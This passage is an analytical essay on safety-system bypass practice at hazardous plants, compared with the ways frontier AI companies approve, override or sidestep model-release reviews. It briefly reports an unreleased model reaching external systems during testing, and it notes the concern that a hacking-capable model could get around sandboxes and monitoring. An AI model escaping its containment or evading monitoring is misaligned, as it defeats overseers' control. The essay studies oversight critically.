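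While the bypass is active, everyone who runs the tank has to know that its overflow protection is off. Clause 11.8.3 requires that an alarm or operating procedure alert the operator. People who were not in the room, including the next shift, can learn of the bypass from the log, and HSE expects outgoing staff to pass on active bypasses both in writing and in conversation. Elliott, who is promoting a rival product, criticises bypasses made through engineering software for being awkward at shift handover and leaving no record of who applied or removed them, but a plant can easily check whether its own system has these faults.

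**Expiry.** Clause 11.8.4 requires a time limit but doesn't cover what happens if the work is unfinished by then. Tracking software can email managers that a bypass is overdue. A timer could switch the safeguard back on automatically, but this might shut the process down needlessly if the new sensor were only half connected. The summary of the Kenexis episode warns that automatic timers can make an engineer "the most hated person in the plant". Under HSE's guide, the company should decide in advance what further assessment and authorisation are required if the technician needs longer.

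The technician tests the new sensor and checks that it reads the true level before removing the bypass. If the sensor wrongly read "full", removing the bypass would close the valve at once. Clause 16.2.3 therefore requires the plant to tell operators what to do before they remove a bypass.

To close out a bypass, someone confirms that the function is working again and closes the record. The IEC standard mentions only in a note that procedures can include a check that bypasses have been removed after testing. But for a new or newly validated system, clause 15.2.8 requires staff to return all bypasses to normal before the hazards are present. Bayer's programmers missed this step with the flow interlock.

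Closing the record and removing the bypass are separate steps, so a busy technician can do only one. If the record is closed while the bypass is still on, anyone who checks the log will think the tank is protected again. Someone therefore has to compare the log with the equipment from time to time.

### Where the time limit comes from

Engineers who calculate how often a safety function will fail have to include the hours it is out of service for repair. Many enter 72 hours. Marszal told listeners that this figure comes from the working week. If a device fails at 5.30 p.m. on a Friday, the day shift can fix it on Monday without anyone coming in over the weekend. He expects the repair itself to take less than a shift.

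So the usual limit reflects when maintenance staff are at work and is not directly tied to how dangerous the process is. But the calculation includes the 72 hours, so the designers must still reach the plant's safety target with that delay. If they can't, they have to improve the equipment or allow less time. Marszal advises taking the limit for each repair or test from the calculation, so that a test modelled as lasting two hours gets two hours.

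But the calculation also assumes that repairs are rare. If a sensor breaks once in twenty years and waits 72 hours for repair, it is out of service for an average of 3.6 hours a year. If the same sensor is bypassed for 72 hours every month, it is out of service for 864 hours a year. Each bypass is within its limit, so a manager who checks them one at a time will see nothing wrong. A plant therefore also needs a limit on the total hours a sensor is bypassed each year.

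### What time in bypass costs

Suppose a safety function fails on 0.5 percent of demands. It lets through one dangerous event in 200, so engineers say it has a risk reduction factor of 200. They grade such functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, with higher levels being more reliable. Level 1 functions fail on 1 to 10 percent of demands and level 2 functions on 0.1 to 1 percent, so this function is at level 2.

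Now suppose the function spends 1 percent of the year, about 88 hours, in bypass with no substitute. During those hours it fails on every demand. Its average probability of failure on demand is

0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01495,

or about 1.5 percent. The risk reduction falls from 200 to 67, and the function drops to level 1. In fact, 44 hours a year is enough to push it over the boundary. The plant paid for a level 2 function and still has all the equipment, but about two-thirds of the remaining failures now come from four days of bypass.

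If an operator stands in for the function as a compensating measure and fails one time in ten, the second part of the sum falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and the average failure rate is about 0.6 percent. If the operator fails half the time, the better end of Goteti's range for people under stress, the function only just stays at level 2.

| Time in bypass each year | Substitute | Average failure on demand | Risk reduction | Level |
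|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not needed | 0.5% | 200 | 2 |
| 88 hours | Operator who fails 1 time in 10 | 0.6% | 168 | 2 |
| 88 hours | Operator who fails 1 time in 2 | 0.995% | 101 | 2, barely |
| 88 hours | None | 1.5% | 67 | 1 |
| 864 hours (72 every month) | None | 10.3% | 10 | Below 1 |

A plant can abuse this arithmetic by assuming a very reliable operator. Under industry guidance that HSE cites, a company that claims an operator will fail less than one time in ten needs a separate safety-critical alarm, specific training and audits of the operator's performance. The guidance advises against ever claiming better than one failure in a hundred. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and operator that together cut risk more than tenfold as a safety instrumented system in their own right. A person watching a gauge therefore can't fully replace the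 function in this example, which fails only one time in 200, but can keep the yearly average acceptable if the bypass is short.

### Why the average misleads at start-up

The sum above assumes that demands are spread evenly over the year, so that 1 percent of the year contains 1 percent of the demands. But plants often bypass safeguards to start up, and demands are likely to be much more frequent in those hours because temperatures and flows are changing and equipment may be fresh from maintenance.

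Suppose the same 88 hours of bypass all fall during start-ups, and that a fifth of the year's demands occur then. The function fails on all of those and on 0.5 percent of the rest:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.204.

The function now fails on about 20 percent of demands and has a risk reduction of about 5, compared with 67 in the earlier sum, although the hours in the log are the same. The share of a fifth is only an illustration, and few plants could give a reliable figure for their own start-ups, but even a tenth would take the function below level 1. The Bayer vessel exploded during a restart with two interlocks in bypass, and a yearly average would have made those few days look unimportant.

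By the same reasoning, a technician who tests a sensor during a quiet, steady run probably adds less risk than average. The choice of day for planned work may therefore matter as much as the number of hours.

Engineers can also remove the need for manual bypasses at start-up. Marszal's standard example is the low-flow safeguard that stops a pump every time someone switches it on. Operators used to bypass the shutdown, start the pump and then turn the protection back on, unless they got distracted and forgot. In the version he recommends, pressing the start button begins a timer. If the flow reaches its normal level and stays there, the protection switches back on automatically. If that doesn't happen within about 30 seconds, the pump stops.

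Other special conditions need similar treatment. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal describes refinery heaters whose tubes fill with solid carbon. Staff clean one tube while oil keeps flowing through the others, and that tube's low-flow safeguard would normally shut down the whole heater. If the designers include a cleaning mode in the safety logic, it disables the safeguard for that tube alone. If they don't, the operators will have to improvise a bypass.

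### What inspectors look for

Britain's HSE recognises IEC 61511 as relevant good practice. At major-hazard sites on land, its inspectors assess the operation and upkeep of safety systems against clause 16, which contains the main bypass rules. These sites must submit safety reports, and HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* allows a company to satisfy this part of the assessment by stating that it follows the standard and including supporting documents. A sample procedure and one set of records show that a procedure exists, but not whether staff follow it on every shift. The guidance also suggests matters for inspectors to follow up on site.

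HSE's guide for offshore installations (current version dated March 2018) covers daily practice in more detail and calls bypasses "overrides" and "inhibits". Inspectors look at both old and current paperwork, and can compare the work permit, the risk assessment, the control room operator's daily log and the bypass log. A bypass that appears in one record but not another is a sign that the log is incomplete.

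Inspectors also question the control room operator, who should know about every active bypass and be able to explain what else would shut the plant down safely. This is a good test because the operator can't pass it by producing a form. Inspectors then check that teams on the installation and onshore both audit the bypasses, and that these audits cover whether staff are applying the substitute protections. The onshore team is further from the daily pressure to produce, although it works for the same company.

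According to the guide, inspectors should be concerned if an emergency shutdown function is bypassed for longer than a single shift, or if a key is left in a bypass panel that nobody is using, since anyone passing could turn it. They should also be concerned if staff routinely skip the risk assessment for short bypasses, or if a technician at a remote panel can disable something without anyone in the control room knowing.

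The general allowance of 72 hours spans six twelve-hour shifts, but it serves a different purpose from the one-shift warning. The 72 hours is an assumption in a reliability calculation, while the single shift is a point at which an inspector should start asking questions. A plant could reasonably use both, with 72 hours as the outer limit and a review at every shift change.

HSE's guide lists what inspectors should look for but gives no figures on how often they find it. Some evidence comes from a related activity, isolating equipment from hazardous fluids before people work on it. Scott Templeton, an HSE offshore inspector quoted in CIR Magazine's *HSE warning over offshore process isolation failures*, said that "the problem is not the procedures on paper" and that people were failing to follow them. Bypass procedures could fail in the same way, but his remark doesn't show how often they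 do.

### How the system decays

A nuisance trip, or spurious trip, occurs when a safeguard stops the process although nothing dangerous is happening. A faulty sensor or a limit set too close to normal operation can cause one. The plant loses production, and restarting it brings its own risks.

Nuisance trips also lead operators to distrust the safeguard. Suppose a function trips falsely twice a year and a real danger arises once in ten years. Over those ten years, 20 of its 21 trips will be false, so an operator who always assumes a false trip will be right 95 percent of the time. Bypassing the function will seem sensible, and each harmless bypass will seem to confirm that. Bayer's operators reasoned this way about the centrifuge trip.

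With a record like that, the plant has to reduce the number of false trips, because telling operators to take every trip seriously won't do much. Clause 16.2.9 requires it to monitor the cause and frequency of false trips, along with any failures of the equipment used in compensating measures. A common remedy is to install three sensors and shut down only when at least two detect a problem. A single faulty sensor then can't stop the process, and a technician can remove one for repair while the other two keep protecting the plant. If operators keep bypassing the same function, the bypass log is useful evidence that it needs repair or redesign.

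Extensions weaken the system more slowly. A technician asks for 72 hours, the replacement part doesn't arrive, and a manager grants another 72. By the third request the bypass feels normal, and seems safe because nothing has happened. But a week without incident is very little evidence of safety, because a function needed once in ten years probably wouldn't have been needed that week anyway. The substitute may also be getting worse, since an operator who watched the gauge closely on the first night will find that harder on the tenth.

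An extension should be harder to get than the original bypass, requiring a more senior approver and a new review of the substitute safeguard. HSE expects a formal operational risk assessment for long-term bypasses of safety-critical equipment and a plan for removing them. A bypass that is called temporary but has no such plan is in effect a permanent change to the plant's design.

Approvals can become a formality even when the form has every required signature. The operations manager may sign because an instrument engineer has already checked the request, while the engineer assumes that operations will examine the substitute safeguard closely. A fourth signature could make this worse by giving each person one more colleague to rely on. A better approach is to make each approver responsible for answering a particular question in writing, such as whether the operator has time to act.

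IEC describes a similar problem in engineering projects as a "checklist mentality", in which teams tick off documents without checking whether the contents are any good. An auditor can look for this problem in a bypass system by choosing a few past requests and asking the people who signed them what the substitute protection was and why they thought it would work. The auditor can also count how many requests the approvers refused, shortened or sent back.

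## Who decides on a release at the leading AI companies

A plant can send a bypass request to someone more senior, but at an AI company the person who wants the release may already be the most senior person there. The companies' safety frameworks vary widely in how much detail they give about who recommends a release, who decides, who learns of the decision and who can reverse it.

### OpenAI: a panel advises and the chief executive decides

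An appendix to OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets out who makes which decisions at the company. OpenAI was still applying this framework in September 2026, despite the planned rewrite. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, refers to the same appendix.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and its chair, who settles what the group recommends when a final decision is needed. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, which OpenAI says combines continuity with fresh views. A member who has advised against several launches therefore needs the chief executive's approval to stay on, and can feel pressure even if nobody makes a threat.

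The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice, and also decides what resources the framework gets, including for extra work on safeguards. The decision about resources can matter as much as the launch decision. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, and a panel that recommends such a safeguard can't allocate the resources for it.

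The board can reverse the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, but no rule requires anyone to tell the committee when the chief executive launches a model against the group's advice.

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that go to the group, the group's decision and its reasoning, so a record should exist. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and could therefore learn of an override before a board member does.

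OpenAI promises to tell the public less. For major deployments, it publishes the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for deploying the model, all of which it may redact or summarise. It doesn't commit to publishing the group's recommendation, so it could give honest reasons for going ahead and leave out that the group had advised waiting.

Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But a chief executive who disagreed with the panel could judge the risks acceptable and launch the model without breaking either document.

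### Anthropic: two people decide and the board hears afterwards

The central document of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report assesses the risks of Anthropic's models and explains whether their benefits justify those risks.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead.

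After approving the report, they must promptly send it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the board. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models pose anyway.

Anthropic has a rule that internal feedback goes upward, and OpenAI has no equivalent. If an Anthropic researcher objects in writing to the risk assessment and the two executives approve it anyway, the objection should reach the people above them. OpenAI's board has an explicit power to reverse a release. Anthropic's policy doesn't mention this power, although Anthropic's board presumably has it as the chief executive's superior. Anthropic's feedback rule does more to prevent quiet overrides than OpenAI's reversal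 power.

The Responsible Scaling Officer appears to have a veto, since the policy calls for approval from both the officer and the chief executive. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and it doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. The officer also interprets the policy. If a rule is unclear, the officer can read it generously and approve the release, and nobody will record an override because the release complies with the policy on that reading.

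Timing leaves a larger gap, because Anthropic doesn't produce a new Risk Report for each release. Suppose the two executives approve a report in August and the company launches a model in October. The officer must still approve relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. But the duty to send the decision and the internal feedback to the board applies to Risk Reports, not to launches between them. The Trust gets regular briefings on plans and risk analyses, but these may not mention that someone objected.

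The policy partly makes up for this for internal deployments. If Anthropic starts using a model internally between reports, and the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones, Anthropic must describe in the next report how it made that decision and discuss whether the decision still looks reasonable in light of new information. Such a review is useful, and few plants do the same for their bypasses, but it may come months after staff began using the model.

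Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July, all of those staff received the unredacted version. The company said it made the change because of its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August ran to 186 pages, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and concluded that Anthropic didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. A director who receives such a long report after the decision would need a short account of who disagreed and why, but the policy doesn't require one.

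### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Four other companies published frameworks in 2025 with much less detail about who decides. They may have changed their procedures since then.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires the company to prepare a safety case once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The company can release the model generally only after a corporate governance body finds that case adequate. The February 2025 version listed a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence as one example of such a body. On paper this is stronger than OpenAI's panel, which only advises, because a release needs the body's approval. But the framework didn't specify who could overrule the body, or whether its members reported to the executives who wanted the launch.

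Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2025, staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates, who make the final decision. In the recommendation, staff have to argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The main document the decision-makers see is therefore a case for release, and there is no equivalent document for an expert who thinks the model should wait. The framework mentions board oversight and internal audit only as part of Microsoft's general corporate procedures.

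Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, left the decision to a leadership team. The team could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release, but the framework didn't identify the team's members. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, provided for "risk owners", employees each responsible for reducing a particular kind of risk. It didn't name anyone who approves a release, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a risk owner could stop one.

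| Company and date of rules | Who can say no | Who can overrule that | Must an overruling be recorded, reported upward or published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | The Safety Advisory Group can advise against release; the chief executive or a delegate can refuse it | The chief executive can overrule the group, and the board can overrule the chief executive | The group's advice is on record. The board can ask for it, but nobody has to send it. OpenAI publishes its reasons for release, not necessarily the advice |
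| Anthropic, 2026 | The chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, by withholding approval | Not specified if the two disagree | Their decision on a Risk Report and the internal feedback go to the board and Trust. Anthropic publishes the report with redactions. There is no matching rule for launches between reports |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A corporate governance body | Not specified | No specific rule |
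| Microsoft, 2025 | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified, apart from general board oversight | No specific rule |
| Meta, 2025 | A leadership team | Not specified | No specific rule |
| xAI, 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | No specific rule |

Where a framework doesn't name anyone who can overrule the decision-maker, the chief executive and the board presumably still can, because they run the company. Without a rule on overrides, nobody has to record one. These companies may well have stricter internal procedures, but outsiders can't rely on them or notice when they change.

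### Changing the criteria instead of overriding them

An executive who can rewrite the criteria has less need to override them. Changes to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follow the same process as releases, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides. For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI presents material changes to the board's safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". It publishes those changes, with reasons, within 30 days, so a new rule could be in force for a month before the public sees it.

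At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company publishes the new version no later than the day it takes effect. It is slightly odd that the chief executive needs the board's approval to edit the policy but normally not to release a model under it. Still, the requirement prevents executives from changing the policy on their own, which remains possible at OpenAI.

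Such changes are frequent. Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026) and the latest policy. Two revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the July revision, a model doesn't cross this threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and that a steady trend may simply continue.

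That reasoning may be sound, and Anthropic published it, which would not happen in a quiet override. But loosening a threshold while testing a model near it may have the same effect as an override. Directors who approve a change could ask which models in testing would be treated differently under the new wording.

The February rewrite went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now presents its fuller list of protections as a recommendation to the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

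Whether or not that argument is right, it makes who decides more important. Under the 2023 policy, a missing safeguard was supposed to be enough to stop a release. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer more often have to judge whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and reasonable people could disagree given the same evidence.

### The case for letting an executive decide

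Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic argues at length in its policy for letting an executive decide, but the case for it is easy to infer from their rules.

One reason to give the chief executive the final decision on a release is accountability. When a committee approves a launch that goes wrong, each member can blame the others, but a chief executive who made the final decision can't. Accountability also depends on someone else knowing what the chief executive knew at the time. If the board never saw the panel's advice, it can't tell a careful decision that turned out badly from a reckless one.

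OpenAI has a fast track for cases in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. The chair of its advisory group then works with the chief executive on an immediate response. It makes sense for one person to be able to act at once when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, but the need for speed is a much better reason to let one person stop a model than to let one person launch it. Except for urgent security fixes, delaying a launch by a week would rarely cause the public serious harm.

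A delay can still set the company back against its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). This explains why executives want control over timing, and it shows the pressure they face when a safety panel asks for more time.

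The strongest part of the case for letting the chief executive decide is that a release involves more than the risks a safety panel studies. The panel may know how well a model's safeguards held up in testing but little about the hospitals that would use the model or the security flaws it could help fix. Somebody has to weigh the risks and benefits together. However, the chief executive also sees the expected revenue, and can easily count a benefit to the company as a benefit to the world. Under both Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules, the decision-maker considers whether benefits justify risks, but neither set includes an instruction to keep these two kinds of benefit separate.

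Executives used their authority to slow development in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Another was a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model reaching external systems during internal testing.

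Anthropic decided in November, without a preceding incident, to pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz adds that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

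These cases suggest that executives do not always choose the faster option. They also show an advantage of executive control, since an advisory panel has no authority over the training schedule and could only have asked for the delays. But they reveal little about overrides, because companies announce their pauses and have no reason to announce that they launched against advice. The public record will therefore make executives look more cautious than they are.

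An executive who chooses to pause a release can also choose to end the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that avoiding a loss of control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. At present, whether they do so depends mostly on their willingness. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures voluntary first steps, which he hopes to formalise over time, and he proposes legislation that would apply to both Anthropic and its competitors.

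### What the EU's code requires

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already sets some requirements for release decisions. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

The code covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over a model. A company must define in advance how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable, normally by setting measurable levels of capability, and it must allow a safety margin. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

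The code therefore has no equivalent of the authorised bypass form that lets a plant manager be open about an override. The company writes the criteria and also judges whether the model meets them. An executive under pressure has a reason to describe the risk as acceptable, because the code offers no way to launch while admitting that the risk is unacceptable.

The code's reporting rules may do more to expose overrides. A company must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must include the company's justification and the conditions that would invalidate it, both of which OpenAI already commits to documenting. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside input informed the decision. OpenAI's public summary of its process doesn't mention documenting this.

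If the company's own safety panel had advised against the release, an accurate description would presumably say so. The code doesn't explicitly ask about internal disagreement, though, and a company could describe the usual sequence of meetings without revealing what anyone recommended. The AI Office could learn much more through this requirement by asking each company for the panel's recommendation and the name of the person who made the final decision.

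Like METR's template, the code assigns some executives to own the risks, another to monitor them and an auditor to check the process. In the code's model arrangement, a board committee oversees all of this. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their work.

None of these roles includes the power to veto a release. A company can follow the model arrangement in full and still let its chief executive launch an AI model over the monitoring executive's objections.

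OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also doesn't specify whether the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited could keep a model out of Europe after the chief executive in San Francisco had approved it. That board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The Irish company formally provides OpenAI's models in the EU and is legally responsible for complying with the code, so its directors have good reason to get an answer in writing before a disagreement arises.

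## Setting what needs approval and what stops a release

The rules about who decides on a release apply only after somebody agrees that the model needs a decision. A team that expects a refusal can avoid one by deciding that the gate doesn't cover its launch, or by adjusting the criteria until the model meets them. Nobody overrules the gatekeeper, and the files contain no refusal. The skipped solvent run at Bayer and the reused variance at Torrance worked similarly.

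Most of the documented AI cases involve OpenAI, perhaps because a lawsuit, a book and a watchdog group have exposed more of its decisions than of its competitors'. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people can avoid a gate than of which company does so most.

### Deciding that a model needs no review

OpenAI and Microsoft shared a safety board that reviewed new models before release. In a deposition shown in court in May 2026, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that chief executive Sam Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass this board. When lawyers asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Another executive, Jason Kwon, gave a different account, and Murati sent the model through the board (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t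 trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026).

Her testimony calls for some caution, because she and Elon Musk, who brought the lawsuit, both now run other AI companies. Harrison Dupré reports no answer from Altman on this point. Even if Altman had simply misunderstood the lawyers, the process was weak. The board should have decided whether the model needed its review, but Murati got the answer second-hand from the chief executive. Lawyers can advise on what a law or contract requires, but whether a model is risky enough to need testing is a different question.

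A company can also skip review by treating a change as just an improvement to a model it has already approved. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. If the safety board had sent its list of approvals straight to the directors, they would have seen the discrepancy at once.

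Small updates can add up to a large change even when everyone describes them honestly. Suppose a company exempts any update that scores less than 20 percent above the previous version on its capability tests. Four updates of 15 percent each would all be exempt, but together they would raise the score about 75 percent above that of the last model the company reviewed (1.15⁴ ≈ 1.75). The company should therefore compare each update with the last fully reviewed model.

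### Calling a launch a test or a preview

Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes this as a test, whereas *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes it as a deployment and lists it among the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023. Both words can be accurate, because giving an unfinished model to real users both tests and deploys it. If a gate covers "deployments" but not "tests", people who want to go ahead can avoid it by calling a deployment a test. As employees of a partner company, Microsoft's staff also might not consider OpenAI's internal rules binding on them.

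A preview can go through the same checks as a full launch. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and the model itself in July, and it published a system card, a public account of a model's tests and safeguards, for the preview too. If a company postpones some of the checks until the full launch, thousands of people may be using the model before those checks are done.

### Keeping the model inside the company

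In November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many of them no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Keeping a dangerous model from the public is sensible, but if the gate covers only public releases, a model that is held back is not reviewed, and the company may use it every day without anyone having approved that use.

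OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to worry about this. A model that is good at hacking and can work for long periods unaided might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that limit it, which could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. The framework therefore requires some safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity capability, the level below Critical. In November 2026, OpenAI described testing whether a model behaves as its developers intend (its alignment) and closely monitoring it during internal deployment.

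External safety testing has sometimes happened late. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked companies whether it came before or after broad internal deployment. According to one response, the external tests for hacking, scheming (hiding aims from developers) and situational awareness (such as a model detecting that it is being tested) all came before. According to another, the external tests finished afterwards. These answers predate the 2026 changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies may now test earlier.

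Even a gate before internal deployment can come too late. The OpenAI models that reached external systems in July 2026 were still in testing, so such a gate would not have applied to them. In September, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would add an earlier gate.

### Changing the criteria shortly before launch

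On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft of its more dangerous models. The only attackers the standard had explicitly left out of scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company working for a government. A new footnote extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described this as "a minor revision" and recorded it in its public version history.

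The timing of the change matters because Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under the ASL-3 protections. Outsiders can't tell whether the company's security would have failed the older wording. If so, the change had the same effect as an override, but nobody had to state that a criterion was unmet. Anthropic was open about the edit, so readers could at least find it and ask about it.

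A company can also remove a whole category of risk from its pre-release tests. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion and manipulation from the risks it tests for. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception "strikes me as a mistake". An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought the company could reasonably handle such misuse through its terms of service, and said the risk was hard to evaluate before deployment.

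That defence is partly built into the framework's own rules. OpenAI puts a risk in its main list only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that tests can measure it. The condition is understandable, since a threshold nobody can measure is of little use, but it means a serious risk can fall outside the gate because the tests for it are poor.

Some criteria aren't written until a model has to meet them. For the Critical level, OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, but didn't describe them. OpenAI faced the question of what would be adequate in August 2026, when Astra looked as if it might be Critical and, as eWeek reported, the company admitted that its safety rulebook was outdated. Halting is a safe default, but whoever then writes the missing standard knows which model has to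 meet it and how much money depends on the result.

### Reading a criterion narrowly

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had shipped it without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. Under SB 53, a California law in force since January, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so the complaint alleged a breach of the law.

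According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI says the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked this ability.

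OpenAI's framework has a table that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. In the row for High cybersecurity, the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the risk column. The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI reads this requirement as applying only to models that also have long-range autonomy. A second table gives that reading some support, because it links a safeguards report on misalignment to long-range autonomy. OpenAI may well be right about what its drafters meant, but the requirement as written doesn't include that condition.

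OpenAI also handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but accepted indirect evidence that the model fell short. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model fell short, since an earlier and weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A written criterion should state what happens when the evidence is unclear, and so should its exceptions.

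The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the launch. The complaint remains an allegation, and Nolan reported that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In September the Midas Project complained again, this time about three launches. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The company published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that the *Preparedness Framework*, under which it had published evaluations, was still the foundation of its approach. A few weeks earlier it had asked California to strengthen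 the same law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

But the two frameworks don't cover the same things. The Midas Project pointed out that the *Preparedness Framework* has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under the law but fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A company with two sets of criteria needs one checklist that includes both, or staff may pass a model under one set and forget the other.

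### Shortening the tests

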